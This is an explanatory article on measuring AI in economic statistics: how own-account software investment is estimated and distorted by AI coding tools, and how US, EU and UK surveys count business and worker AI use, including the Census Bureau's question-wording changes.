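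Suppose a country has a GDP of €300 billion and employs 50,000 developers on in-house systems, at €60,000 per developer a year. Their total labour cost is €3 billion. If they spend half their time on new software (a 50% time share), the labour cost of that software is €1.5 billion. If other costs add half of that amount, own-account investment is €2.25 billion. The table shows how the result changes with the time share and the allowance for other costs.

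| Time share | Other costs at 50% of labour costs | Other costs at 100% of labour costs |
|---|---|---|
| 35% (ONS, web and systems designers) | €1.58 billion | €2.10 billion |
| 41% (Slovenian survey) | €1.85 billion | €2.46 billion |
| 50% (usual assumption) | €2.25 billion | €3.00 billion |
| 62% (1981 study) | €2.79 billion | €3.72 billion |

The highest estimate is more than twice the lowest, a difference of about 0.7% of GDP. The developers, their pay and the software are the same in every estimate.

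Countries used both allowances for other costs in practice. Canada's was about 50%, based on firms that mainly wrote custom software or did contract programming. The US allowance was about 100%, based on service industries more generally, where labour is a smaller part of costs. Denmark's was 150%, partly because it included a profit margin. The task force thought Canada's allowance was more reasonable than the US one, but wanted further investigation.

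A wrong time share distorts growth rates less than levels. If an office uses 50% every year and the true share is 40%, its figure is a quarter too high every year, but the growth rate is correct as long as the true share stays constant.

The task force considered leaving out own-account software but rejected the idea because firms were outsourcing more of their software development. If the accounts included only purchased software, every program a firm ordered from a contractor instead of writing itself would look like new investment.

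### The remedies and how far countries adopted them

Lequiller and colleagues recommended that every country estimate software investment independently of what businesses capitalise. They preferred surveys in the long run, provided the questions covered all software spending and followed the SNA's definition. Australia already asked such questions. Other countries were to use the supply-side method until they did too.

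For own-account software, countries were to include the work from functional analysis to programming, testing and documentation, but not feasibility studies, training or maintenance. Countries without reliable data on developers' time could use 50%, but only as an upper limit. They were to base the allowance for other costs on the computer industry, preferably on custom software developers, and include a profit margin.

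According to the OECD, a large majority of its members accepted the principle of the recommendations in October 2002, but changing the estimates took much longer. Eurostat-OECD found that by 2020 most countries were using the cost method for own-account software, though the share of staff time they counted as writing software ranged from 10% to 100%. Some of that range is legitimate, since an IT director probably writes less software than a programmer. But about half of the countries still left wear on equipment out of the costs, which lowers their estimates for no good reason.

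Countries also differed in how they measured purchased software. Almost half surveyed buyers, and about as many worked from supply. Only a few reconciled the two, although that is the best way to find errors. Some countries treated a large part of software publishers' output as investment, while others treated almost all of it as a running cost. The 2002 disagreement between France and the United States therefore persisted, in a more extreme form, among the countries surveyed for the 2020 report.

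### When AI writes the code

AI causes few problems in measuring the value of software that firms sell, because that software has a price. Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2025), economists at the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles US GDP, give an example in *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence*. A software company pays $25 for three months' use of an AI code generator and sells the resulting program for $100. The $25 is a running cost, the $100 is investment by the customer, and GDP rises by $100, of which $25 comes from the AI provider and $75 from the software company. Any productivity gain from the code generator is part of the software company's profits, but it can't be identified separately in the accounts.

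Own-account software has no price, so a change in how firms produce it directly changes the estimate of its value. For example, a firm might have 20 in-house developers who each cost €60,000 a year and spend half their time on new software. With other costs at 50% of labour costs, the formula values their output at €900,000 a year. If the firm then starts paying €200,000 a year for an AI coding service and needs only ten developers to produce the same software, the formula values that output at €450,000.

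Part of that fall is an error. Under the SNA, services a firm uses to make an asset are part of the asset's cost, so the estimate should include the €200,000, and the correct figure is €650,000. The formula would give this figure if the allowance for other costs rose from 50% to about 117%. Statistical offices usually base this allowance on data from the computer services industry. It will rise as that industry spends more on AI, but only when the offices update it. It will also be wrong for firms that use AI much more or less than that industry does.

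At current prices, the rest of the fall, from €900,000 to €650,000, correctly reflects the lower cost of making the software. But if the office adjusts for inflation with an index of developers' wages, the result will wrongly show the firm producing less software than before. If the firm instead keeps all 20 developers and they produce twice as much, an estimate based only on their pay and time will not change.

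The time share is also less likely to stay constant. Checking code that an AI system has written is testing, so it counts as investment, but repairing that code a year later is maintenance. If AI speeds up new development more than maintenance, developers could spend a smaller share of their time on new software while producing more of it. The task force also assumed that people outside software occupations write very little software, so the formula leaves out a tool that an accountant builds with a chatbot, even if the tool is useful.

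Counting code instead of hours would not solve the problem. *Code vs. ship*, by the asset manager Robeco, summarises an NBER paper of May 2026 in which developers with AI wrote or edited nearly 300% more code files but released only 30% more software products. This account is second-hand, but if it is accurate, the number of files would be a very poor measure of investment.

AI subscriptions again raise the question of which software spending to count as investment. The 2002 task force recommended treating a software licence as investment if the buyer intends to use the software for more than a year, even if the licence is shorter. Highfill and colleagues treat their three-month licence as a running cost. Statisticians could apply either treatment to a firm that keeps renewing such a licence, so two countries could again record the same spending differently. Company accounts won't resolve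 this, because US accounting rules have no standard specific to AI. *How To Account for AI Spend Under U.S. GAAP* (2026), a guide from the accounting firm Crowe, notes that companies therefore have to apply rules for internal software and R&D that mostly predate generative AI.

Statistical agencies have published little on AI-written code in own-account software. BEA's *Digital Economy* page lists the bureau's AI papers up to July 2026, on subjects such as costs, prices and productivity, but none has a title about this problem. The closest work concerns data that firms produce for themselves, which the 2025 SNA adds to the list of assets. Calderon and Rassier (2022) replaced the fixed time share with estimates for each occupation, which they used a machine-learning model to derive from the text of online job advertisements. They estimated that US businesses invested $186 billion in such data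 in 2021.

An office could apply the same method to developers and update it every year. But job advertisements describe the work an employer wants done, not how staff divide their week, and they would probably lag behind a rapid change in coding practice. BEA's *Research Spotlight* on its newer estimates for data still lists as an open question what share of each occupation's work to count. In *Making AI Count*, Coyle and Poquiz (2025) argue more broadly for statistics based on tasks and outcomes. For software, that could mean asking firms what they built and what it cost, including spending on AI services, which is close to the survey the task force wanted in 2002.

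Analysts already use the existing series as evidence about AI. *AI and the rise of software investment* (Maharaj, Forshay and Redmond, 2026), an article from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, suggests that rapid growth in software investment from 2021 to 2024 may be one sign of increasing AI use. This is plausible for purchased software, since firms buy AI products, but much less certain for own-account software, where AI can lower the estimate by reducing the number of developers a firm needs. According to FRED's *Private Fixed Investment in Intellectual Property Products*, a data series based on BEA figures, US own-account software investment grew by about 10% in both 2022 and 2023 but by less than 5% in 2024, when it reached $97.4 billion. The slowdown could mean that firms wrote less new software, or that they wrote more of it with fewer people.

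## The US Census Bureau's question on business use of AI

Data on software spending can't show how many firms use AI, so the US Census Bureau asks them. According to its surveys, 3.2% of firms used AI in the late 2010s and 25% did in autumn 2026. About 7 percentage points of that increase came from one change in the question's wording in November 2025. The Bureau has used five main versions of the question since 2018. The latest, introduced in October 2026, replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence".

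### From an annual survey to a fortnightly one

The Bureau first collected figures on AI through its Annual Business Survey, which goes to about 300,000 firms in most years. *Measuring Artificial Intelligence Use by Businesses* (Dinlersoz, Foster and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Bureau's researchers developed the questions. The 2018 survey listed ten advanced technologies and asked firms how intensively they had used each in 2017. Researchers later classed five of the ten as related to AI: machine learning, machine vision, natural language processing, voice recognition and automated guided vehicles. Fewer than 6% of firms used any of the five.

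The 2019 survey asked about AI by name and covered 2016 to 2018. Firms could say that they did not use AI, had tested it, or used it at a low, moderate or high level. This time, 3.2% of firms reported using AI. The two surveys covered overlapping years, so the lower figure can't mean that firms had stopped using AI. Dinlersoz and colleagues suggest that the earlier survey's list of technologies captured a broader range of uses. Early voice recognition, for example, relied on methods that few people would now call AI. The results of a 2021 survey of manufacturing plants were just as sensitive to the definition: 23% of plants used AI in some form, but only 13% did under a narrower definition like that of the annual survey.

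Annual results usually describe business as it was two years earlier. This was too slow once firms started trying large language models, so in September 2023 the Bureau added two questions to its fortnightly Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS). One asked whether the business had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the last two weeks, and the other asked whether it expected to do so in the next six months. The examples of AI were machine learning, natural language processing, virtual agents and voice recognition. In the first round, 3.7% of businesses said they had used AI in this way.

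### How the survey works

The Bureau draws a new sample of about 1.2 million businesses every year and divides it into six panels of about 200,000, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026). It sends the questionnaire to a different panel every two weeks, so each business receives it every 12 weeks, four or five times in all. The sample is drawn from nearly all businesses with employees, except farms, railways, religious organisations and a few other groups.

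The survey is voluntary, and most businesses don't respond. Allen counted about 20,000 responses per round in late 2025, or roughly one for every ten businesses contacted. The Bureau adjusts for this by giving more weight to respondents from states, industries and size bands with low response. But the top size band starts at 20 employees, so a restaurant with 25 staff is in the same band as a company with 25,000. If the largest companies respond less often than others in that band, the adjustment won't correct for it. The resulting error would hardly affect the estimated share of firms that use AI, because large companies are so few, but it could affect the estimated share of workers whose employers use AI.

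The survey also counts businesses that answer "do not know" in the total, which lowers its rates. Researchers left these answers out when they calculated rates from the annual survey. By February 2024 the BTOS rate had reached 5.4%. If a tenth of respondents did not know, leaving them out would raise it to 6.0%, which would be the figure to compare with the annual survey's 3.2%.

Confidentiality rules remove less from this survey than from the R&D statistics. The Bureau rounds its response counts, and it withheld the AI use rate for utilities in early 2024. It also withholds any estimate whose standard error is more than half the estimate. The Census Project's *STANDARD DEVIATIONS* (2026) reports that a 2026 Commerce Department order bars the Bureau from adding random noise to protect data. However, this survey's published methods rely on rounding and withholding estimates.

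Firms that operate in several industries create a larger gap, because the Bureau counts them in the national total but not in any industry's figure. The rate for retail, for instance, leaves out a retailer that also runs a large software business. The Bureau's researchers had considered asking companies that sell AI how many businesses used their products, but colleagues judged this infeasible, partly because the results might reveal too much about individual companies.

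### The change of November 2025

The phrase "in producing goods or services" was meant to be narrow. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) explains that the Bureau wanted to capture significant use of AI, not simple tasks such as drafting emails. But the distinction is difficult to apply outside a factory. Using an AI program to prepare accounts is producing a service when an accountancy firm does it for clients, but not when a bakery uses the same program for its own accounts.

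The St. Louis Fed economists used European data to estimate how many AI-using firms the phrase left out. About 21% of EU firms that used AI used it in production, compared with 35% that used it in marketing and sales. If American firms were similar, the Bureau's question missed most of the firms that used AI.

The Bureau was already planning a supplement, a longer set of questions on AI that would cover the other parts of a business. The Bureau's *Cognitive Interviewing for the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS)* set out a plan to test the supplement in up to 30 interviews. Interviewers were to prioritize firms that had reported using AI and do only "minimal probing" on the survey's regular questions. Testing ended on 20 June 2025.

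The U.S. Census Bureau's *Non-Substantive Change Request* (2025), which followed the tests, gives one numerical result, that the questionnaire with the supplement would take about 20 minutes. It also says that the Bureau replaced an earlier question on AI technologies with separate questions on techniques and business functions to make the concepts clearer. It does not say how firms had understood "producing goods or services". Thirty interviews were too few to show how much a new phrase would change a national figure, and because the Bureau focused on known users, it heard from few firms that used AI without recognising it.

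On 17 November 2025 the Bureau replaced "in producing goods or services" with "in any of its business functions" and kept the same examples. The measured rate rose from about 10% to 17%. Little of this increase was real growth. A government shutdown had cancelled three rounds of the survey, so about six weeks separated the last round with the old wording from the first with the new. Allen found that the rate had risen by 3.9 points over the previous year, and at that pace six weeks would add less than half a point. The two questions measure different concepts, so the figures since November 2025 form a new series.

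There are two reasonable objections to the change. The broader question counts a firm where one employee uses a chatbot to write advertisements, which the original designers had wanted to avoid. The change also ended a two-year series just as adoption was speeding up. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) describes a chart of the survey's data, published by the asset manager Apollo in September 2025, in which AI use among firms with 250 or more employees fell from around 14% to 12%. The fall may have been chance, because the figure for large firms rested on only a few hundred responses per round. The old series ended a few weeks later, before anyone could tell whether the fall was real.

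The first objection is the weaker one, because the old question did not measure how important AI was to a firm either. A factory that tried AI once on its production line counted as a user, but a retailer that ran all its marketing with AI did not. A separate question on the extent of use, like the one the ONS added in Britain, deals with trivial use more directly.

The way the Bureau made the change is harder to defend. It could have asked both the old and new questions for a few months. The regular questionnaire took ten minutes or less, and the Bureau had just proposed cutting it from 26 questions to 16, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Supporting Statement A 2.26.2025* (2025). That document also describes a plan to leave the regular AI questions unchanged while the supplement asked about other business functions, so that all six panels would have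 answered on both the narrow and the broad concept within 12 weeks. Instead, the Bureau reworded the regular question on the day the supplement began, and so lost the period in which both concepts would have been measured.

The new wording probably still misses some AI use. In Europe, the share of firms using AI for any purpose is about five times the share using it in production. The St. Louis Fed economists applied this ratio to the US figure for early 2025 and projected that 34% of US firms used AI for some purpose, twice the 17% measured with the new question at the end of 2025. They suggest that fewer firms say yes to a single general question than to Europe's list of specific technologies. The projection itself is less reliable, because it assumes that American firms divide their AI use between production and other purposes as European firms do. The same method would give an even less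 plausible 45% if applied to the US figure for October 2025.

### Joining the two series

The simplest way to get a single series starting in 2023 is to splice the two series at the November 2025 jump, either by multiplying every earlier figure by 1.7 or by adding 7 percentage points to it.

| Period | Old question | Multiplied by 1.7 | Plus 7 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 3.7% | 6.3% | 10.7% |
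| February 2024 | 5.4% | 9.2% | 12.4% |
| Early 2025 | about 7% | 11.9% | 14.0% |
| Autumn 2025 | about 10% | 17.0% | 17.0% |

The share of firms using AI grew in about two years to 2.7 times its original level if the first method is right, or to about 1.6 times if the second is. An economist asking whether AI spread faster than earlier technologies could reach opposite conclusions from the same survey.

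Differences between industries offer some evidence that adding a constant to the old rates adjusts for the new wording better than multiplying them does. Allen reports that the change of wording raised the rate by 10.6 points in professional services, from about 23% to 33%, and by 7.5 points in manufacturing, from about 5% to 12%. Multiplying the old rates by 1.7 would have predicted 38% and 8%, while adding 7 points would have predicted 30% and 12%, which is closer in both cases. If the same pattern held over time, multiplying would make adoption in 2023 look too low.

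But industries in 2025 are a poor guide to the whole economy in 2023. Many of the uses that the old question missed, such as writing marketing copy, became much easier with large language models, which few firms had adopted by September 2023. If those uses were still rare then, adding 7 points would greatly overstate AI use, and even multiplying might. The true figure can't be below 3.7%, since a firm that used AI in production also used it in a business function, but the survey data are consistent with any figure from 3.7% to 10.7% or a little above.

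The Bureau could have settled part of this with a short overlap, giving half of one panel the old question and the other half the new one. With about 10,000 responses to each, it could have measured the difference to within about one percentage point. That would have made the link between the two questions precise for late 2025 and removed the effect of the shutdown, but it would not have shown how many firms used AI for marketing in 2023.

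### The supplement and the two ways of weighting

The supplement ran from 17 November 2025 to 8 February 2026, and the Bureau pooled the answers from all six panels. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function. Weighted by employment, the figure was 32%.

The gap arises because large firms are more likely to use AI. Willison calculated average rates over the six rounds to early October 2026 of 40.7% for firms with 250 or more employees, 21.1% for those with five to nine, and 23.3% for those with one to four. Weighting the rate for each size class by its share of US employment, using Allen's figures, gives about 34%, compared with about 23% of firms. The 34% is probably too low, because the calculation applies the same rate to companies with 300 workers and those with 300,000.

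Changes in the question have affected the two rates very differently.

| Period | What the Bureau asked about | Share of firms | Share weighted by employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Five AI-related technologies | under 6% | 18% |
| 2016–2018 | AI | 3.2% | 12.6% |
| September 2023 | AI in producing goods or services, last two weeks | 3.7% | 4.5% |
| February 2024 | The same | 5.4% | nearly 9% |
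| November 2025 to January 2026 | AI in any business function | 18% | 32% |

On these figures, the share of firms using AI rose slightly between the 2019 annual survey and September 2023, while the employment-weighted share fell by almost two thirds. Large firms are very unlikely to have abandoned AI on that scale. The annual survey covered three years instead of two weeks, was not limited to production, and left out "do not know" answers, which may be more common in large firms, where the person filling in the form can't see what every department does. Anyone who followed only the share of firms would have thought the two surveys agreed well.

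The supplement also measured how deeply firms had adopted AI. It listed 15 business functions, including finance, human resources, customer service and research, and 57% of the firms that used AI used it in three or fewer. The most common were sales and marketing (52% of these AI-using firms), strategy and business development (45%), and information technology (41%). About two thirds of AI-using firms used it only to help with tasks, not to take them over.

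The Bureau separately asked firms whether their workers used AI in their tasks, and 23% said yes, or 41% when weighted by employment. Only 18% of firms reported using AI in a business function, so some firms do not count their employees' use as their own. The Bureau added the question partly to measure this difference between formal and informal use. The result suggests that a manager can truthfully answer no to the regular question while the staff use chatbots every day.

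The supplement also repeated a question from the early 2024 supplement about whether AI had changed the firm's total employment in the last six months. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, points out that the answers were almost the same. In 2024, 2.8% reported an increase and 2.6% a decrease, compared with 2.3% and 2.0% two years later. But in 2024 the Bureau asked this question only of firms that had reported using AI. If it did the same the second time, as its plans suggest, the similar percentages applied to a group of firms more than three times as large. The numbers of firms that added and cut jobs because of AI would then both have risen substantially.

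### What workers report

Surveys of workers find more AI use than the survey of firms does. In March 2026, 55% of workers in the U.S. Census Bureau's Household Trends and Outlook Pulse Survey said they had used AI on the job for at least one of 11 tasks, according to the Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026). The polling firm Gallup put the share at 50% in the first quarter, as The Common Sense's *Half Of US Workers Now Use AI At Work* (2026) reports. The estimate of 41% for November 2025 comes from the Real-Time Population Survey, an academic survey that covers only generative AI.

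These headline figures differ by up to 14 points, but the surveys agree closely on daily use.

| Survey | Date | Any use at work | Daily use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-Time Population Survey | November 2025 | 41% | 12% |
| Gallup | First quarter of 2026 | 50% | 13% |
| Census Bureau household survey | March 2026 | 55% | about 13% |

The Bureau reports that 24% of workers who had ever used AI at work used it daily, which comes to 13% of all workers. Much of the disagreement over "any use" therefore comes from occasional users. Gallup counts people who use AI a few times a year, and the Bureau's question has no time limit, so it includes someone who tried a chatbot once in 2024. An exception to this pattern is Pew Research Center, which put the share of workers using AI on the job at only about one in five in October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Half of employed AI users now use it for work*.

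Some of the gap between workers and firms comes from weighting, since a random sample of workers contains many people from large firms, but weighting doesn't explain all of it. According to the supplement, 41% of employees worked at firms where workers used AI. In the Real-Time Population Survey, 41% of the workforce used generative AI at work. Both figures could be right for the same workers only if everyone at those firms used AI and nobody elsewhere did. Part of the discrepancy arises because the business survey excludes government employees and self-employed people without staff. Most of the rest is probably use that managers don't know about or don't think worth reporting.

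Allen recommends the business survey for the share of firms that have adopted AI and the Real-Time Population Survey for the share of workers who use generative AI. He suggests a survey of executives for access to AI at work, though its estimate of 78% is best read as an upper limit. He also notes that staff had reasons to hide their use of generative AI a few years ago, when it was new, whereas managers may now feel social pressure to report some.

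### From "Artificial Intelligence" to "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which makes "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI in official documents and communications (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The administration says it changed the term because the old name suggests the technology merely copies human thinking.

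The order changed the name but not the legal definition, since it defines Super Intelligence, or SI, as whatever US law already defines as AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). It exempts existing rules, contracts and grants, and applies only as far as the law allows. It also gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a definition for Congress and consider whether that definition should replace the statutory one. That period ended on 28 November, and the administration does not appear to have published a definition by early December.

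The Bureau changed its questionnaire from the round that began on 19 October 2026. The question, which Willison reproduces, now asks about the use of "Super Intelligence or SI" and explains in brackets that this used to be called AI. It still covers every part of the business. The Bureau says it updated the wording because of the order. Under the UN's principles, statistical agencies choose their methods on professional grounds, but this term came from a government-wide rule on language. The Bureau had said in 2025 that it would allow 30 days of public comment before any substantive revision of the survey. The new wording was in use 20 days after the order, so the Bureau must have treated the change as non-substantive or made an exception.

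The examples in the question also changed. In November 2025 they were techniques, such as machine learning and voice recognition. The new ones are applications, including data analysis, customer service, pricing, and generative tools for marketing or coding. The Swedish tests found that respondents often rely on examples more than on definitions. A manager who doesn't know whether the company uses "natural language processing" may well know that it uses a chatbot for customer service, so the new examples could raise the measured rate. The new term could lower it, since many people understand "superintelligence" as AI far more capable than humans and might answer no if they miss the explanation in brackets. The Bureau may have introduced the new examples with the new term or earlier in 2026. If both changes came at once, their effects could partly cancel out.

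The Bureau began publishing results with the new wording in early November. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultancy's compilation of the Bureau's figures, shows that 24.6% of businesses reported using AI in the last round with the old term, then 24.2% and 25.0% in the first two rounds with the new one. The rate had been rising by about 0.3 points per round since November 2025, which would have taken it to 24.9% and then 25.2%. Both results were below this trend, but with about 20,000 responses per round, chance can easily move an estimate by half a point. The results rule out an effect as large as that of November 2025, but not a small one.

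Because the panels rotate, a better comparison is between the same panel's answers before and after the change of term. The Bureau started a new annual sample at the end of July 2026, so the panel that first answered about "SI" in October should be the one that answered about "AI" 12 weeks earlier. Its rate rose from 21.8% to 24.2%, and the next panel's rose from 22.4% to 25.0%. At the earlier trend, 12 weeks would have added about 1.9 points, so neither panel shows any sign that the new term reduced reported use. However, not every business responds both times, and a change in who responded could hide a small effect.

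The most reliable test would be to randomly split a panel in half and give one half the old term and the other the new term in the same two weeks. The Bureau does not appear to have published such a test, but it could still learn more from the responses it is already collecting. By mid-January 2027, all six panels will have answered both versions. The Bureau could then count how many individual businesses switched from yes to no when the term changed, and compare that with how many switched between earlier rounds.

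## Surveys of AI use in Europe and the United Kingdom

In the European Union, 27 national statistical offices collect data on AI use and revise their questions together once a year, whereas the US Census Bureau runs its AI survey alone and can reword a question within weeks. The EU survey put the share of firms using AI at 7.7% in 2021 and 20.0% in 2025. The United Kingdom has its own fortnightly survey, which gave 35% in June 2026. But when researchers asked senior executives in the UK nearly the same question, the result was 71%, so the result can depend heavily on which firms a survey reaches and who answers for them.

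### A shared questionnaire

Regulation (EU) 2019/2152, a framework law on business statistics, covers data on how firms use information and communication technology (ICT). Each year, an implementing regulation sets out what data countries must supply. Eurostat negotiates a model questionnaire with the national statistical offices and the main users of the data, and each office translates it and sends it to a sample of firms. The 2025 samples included 157,000 enterprises, roughly one in ten of the firms the survey covers. Offices generally divide firms into groups by industry and size and draw a random sample within each group. This gives them enough large firms to measure, although large firms make up only 3% of the total.

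The questionnaire also specifies who should answer, whereas the US survey does not. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), the research behind the St. Louis Fed's article on survey wording, quotes the instruction that the respondent should be the ICT manager or a senior colleague in that department or, in a smaller firm, the managing director or owner. It should not be someone who deals only with accounts.

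National offices collect the answers early in the year and send Eurostat the totals in the autumn, for publication in December or January. Eurostat never receives the answers of individual firms. This protects confidentiality, but it means that Eurostat and outside researchers can't recalculate a figure under a different definition; only the national offices can.

### Internet access and e-commerce

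The survey has run since 2002, long enough to show which questions produce comparable figures over time. Eurostat rates comparability as very good for its internet access figures since 2003 but only satisfactory for its e-commerce figures.

Internet access is easy to report because it is a yes-or-no question. The question stayed valid as fibre replaced slow telephone lines, but the answers didn't show that connections had improved. E-commerce is harder to report because someone has to decide what counts as an electronic order (whether to include one typed into an email, for example). The answer may change as trading habits do, and Eurostat had to change its definitions to keep up. The sales values also depend partly on respondents' estimates, and the firms in the sample change from year to year.

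The question on AI use has a yes or no answer, like the one on internet access, but what it covers keeps changing, as with e-commerce.

Every added question also takes up firms' time. Eurostat last described measuring this in 2010, when the questionnaire took an average of 40 minutes in the 19 countries that asked about it. National averages ranged from under 20 minutes to over 80. To limit the burden, statistical offices ask some questions only every two or three years. The AI questions appeared in 2021 and then every year from 2023, so the EU has no figure for 2022, the year ChatGPT was released.

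### The AI list and the item added in 2025

Eurostat's survey listed seven AI technologies in 2024 and eight in 2025, which is why accounts of the survey disagree about the number. Bick and colleagues, who reproduce the 2025 list, mark the eighth item, AI that generates pictures, video or audio, as "added in 2025".

The addition was reasonable because, as Bick and colleagues point out, a design studio that used AI only to generate images could count as a non-user before 2025. But the change also means that the 2024 and 2025 figures don't measure exactly the same thing. The table below compares the headline rates reported by The Sofia Globe (2025) with those for the analysis of written language, an older item that the change did not directly affect.

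| Survey year | Items on the list | Firms using any AI | Firms using AI to analyse text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 7 | 7.7% | – |
| 2023 | 7 | 8.1% | 2.9% |
| 2024 | 7 | 13.5% | 6.9% |
| 2025 | 8 | 20.0% | 11.8% |

The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* gives the text figure for 2025. EU Reporter's *Artificial intelligence* gives the 2024 figure and a rise of 4.0 percentage points since 2023.

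The new item can't account for most of the growth. The share of firms analysing text with AI rose by 4.9 points in 2025, more than it rose in 2024, and it grew proportionally faster than the headline rate.

It is less certain that adoption sped up. The headline rate rose by 5.4 points in 2024 and by 6.5 points in 2025, a difference of 1.1 points. If 1.1% of firms used AI to generate pictures, video or audio and for nothing else on the list, the apparent acceleration came entirely from the new item. That is quite possible. Visual content creation, which the British survey lists separately, was the second most common use of AI in that survey in June 2026, at 16% of firms. But many of these firms would also use a chatbot and so count as users anyway.

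The national offices could largely settle this without another survey. They have each firm's answers to all eight items, so they can count the firms that ticked only the new item and subtract them from the total. This correction would be imperfect, since a firm that generated images in 2024 may have ticked the nearest available item, but it would be much better than splicing the series by guesswork. The US Census Bureau cannot do the same for its change of November 2025, because it replaced one question with another.

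The addition causes fewer problems for comparisons between countries in 2025, because the model questionnaire introduced it everywhere at once.

Eurostat's *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026) still gives the 20% for 2025. The 2026 figure does not appear to be out yet, although the previous one was published on 11 December. The European Commission published a figure of 42% in October 2026, described in The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026), but it comes from a Eurobarometer, an opinion survey separate from Eurostat's series. Small, medium-sized and "mid-cap" firms were asked about AI together with "algorithmic management", which includes scheduling software that may contain no AI. Comparing the 42% with the 20% would wrongly suggest that AI use had doubled.

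### How small firms determine the EU rate

The EU rate weights each size group by its share of firms, so it mostly reflects small firms. Namirial, which sells digital signatures, gives the 2025 rates as 17% for small firms, just over 30% for medium-sized firms and 55% for large firms.

| Number of workers | Share of firms | Rate of AI use | Contribution to EU rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–49 | 83% | 17% | 14.1 points |
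| 50–249 | 14% | about 30% | 4.2 points |
| 250 or more | 3% | 55% | 1.7 points |
| All | 100% | | 20.0% |

These rates come from a vendor's blog, which is a weak source, but they reproduce the total almost exactly. They are also close to official figures for Ireland, where the national statistical office (CSO) found rates of 17.2%, 28.6% and 57.7%, and a total of 20.2%.

About 70% of the EU firms that use AI have fewer than 50 workers. If every large firm in the EU adopted AI, the headline rate would rise by only 1.4 points, although this would affect a great many workers. The rate for large firms was 28% in 2021, according to Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence in enterprises* (2024), and has roughly doubled in the four years since.

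In 2025 AI use ranged from 42.0% of firms in Denmark to 5.2% in Romania (Cyprus Mail, 2025), and most of that difference is probably real. Differences in firm size explain very little of the variation between member states. If a country had twice the usual share of medium-sized firms, 28% instead of 14%, and correspondingly fewer small ones, its total would be only about 2 points higher at EU-wide rates. Translation and non-response might account for a few more points, but could hardly explain a gap of 37. Bick and colleagues also find that richer countries tend to have higher rates, and that countries where many firms report using AI are generally those where many workers do.

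### The British survey

The UK's Business Insights and Conditions Survey uses a different list of technologies. Its first estimate was that around 12% of firms used AI in September 2023, which is fairly close to the 9% that another ONS survey, on management practices, found for 2023.

ONS reports that in June 2026, 18% of firms used large language models, 16% used AI for visual content creation, 12% for data processing with machine learning, 6% for image processing, and 2% each for robotics and other AI. Dividing the sum of these rates, 56%, by the 35% of firms that used any AI gives the average of 1.6 technologies per adopter. The average has changed little since 2023 because most of the growth came from new adopters, who often start with one technology. Among firms using AI, 15% said that more than half of their staff used it in their daily work.

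Rates ranged from 58% in information and communication to 13% in construction. They varied less by firm size than in the EU. Among firms with fewer than ten employees, which the headline rate excludes, 28% used AI, compared with 49% of firms with 250 or more. Larger firms were much more likely to say they were unsure how extensively they used AI.

ONS says in its article that 38,637 firms responded, but this may be the number it contacted. At the reported response rate of 26.7%, getting that many responses would have meant contacting about 145,000 firms in a fortnight, nearly as many as the EU-wide survey contacts in a year. If 38,637 is the number contacted, about 10,300 firms replied, which would still be enough to keep sampling error small.

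Most of the 15-point gap between Britain (35%) and the EU (20%) comes from comparing different dates, because the British figure is about 16 months newer. ONS describes the rise in Britain since 2023 as steady. If the British rate rose by the same number of points each month, it was about 24% in early 2025, when EU offices were collecting their data. If it grew by the same percentage each month, it was about 21%. The few points that remain are too small to interpret, because the surveys use different lists.

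### Asking executives instead

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) gives much higher estimates. It surveyed nearly 6,000 executives and found that 69% of firms were using AI. The researchers added questions to four existing business panels between November 2025 and January 2026. The Atlanta Fed, the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank run three of the panels, and Macquarie University runs the one in Australia. The share of firms using AI was 78% in the United States, 71% in the UK, 65% in Germany and 59% in Australia.

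The panels have clear strengths. In the US and British ones, staff recruit executives by telephone and confirm who they are, and nobody is paid to take part. The panels also existed before the AI questions, so executives did not join because AI interested them. *Firm Data on AI* reports that these executives' figures for sales and employment growth have followed national totals closely over the past decade. This supports the panels' figures on sales and jobs but doesn't test their figures on AI, because a panel can represent the business cycle well and still contain too many early adopters of AI.

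The UK is the best test of why the estimates differ, because the executives chose from almost the same list of technologies as in the ONS survey. The only notable addition was autonomous vehicles, which 3% of firms across the four countries used, so wording can explain very little of the gap between 71% and 35%.

| UK measure | Period | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Firms with 10 or more employees, official survey | June 2026 | 35% |
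| Firms with 250 or more employees, official survey | June 2026 | 49% |
| Executive panel | February–April 2025 | 61% |
| Executive panel | November 2025–January 2026 | 71% |
| Workers using generative AI in their jobs | January–February 2026 | 36% |
| People in work using AI for work or education | May–June 2026 | 55% |

The gap between the two surveys' results would have been even wider if they had been run on the same date. The executives answered about half a year before the firms in the ONS survey, and their rate of AI use had been rising by about one percentage point a month.

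Firm size explains only part of the gap. The firms that Yotzov and colleagues sampled had a median size of about 250 employees, according to slides they presented in June 2026, whereas most firms in the ONS population are far smaller. The 71% also weights firms by employment. But in the researchers' regressions on the British data, which appear to count each firm once, the average rate was still 63.6%. That average includes answers from early 2025, when AI use was lower, yet it is well above the 49% that ONS found a year later among firms with 250 or more employees.

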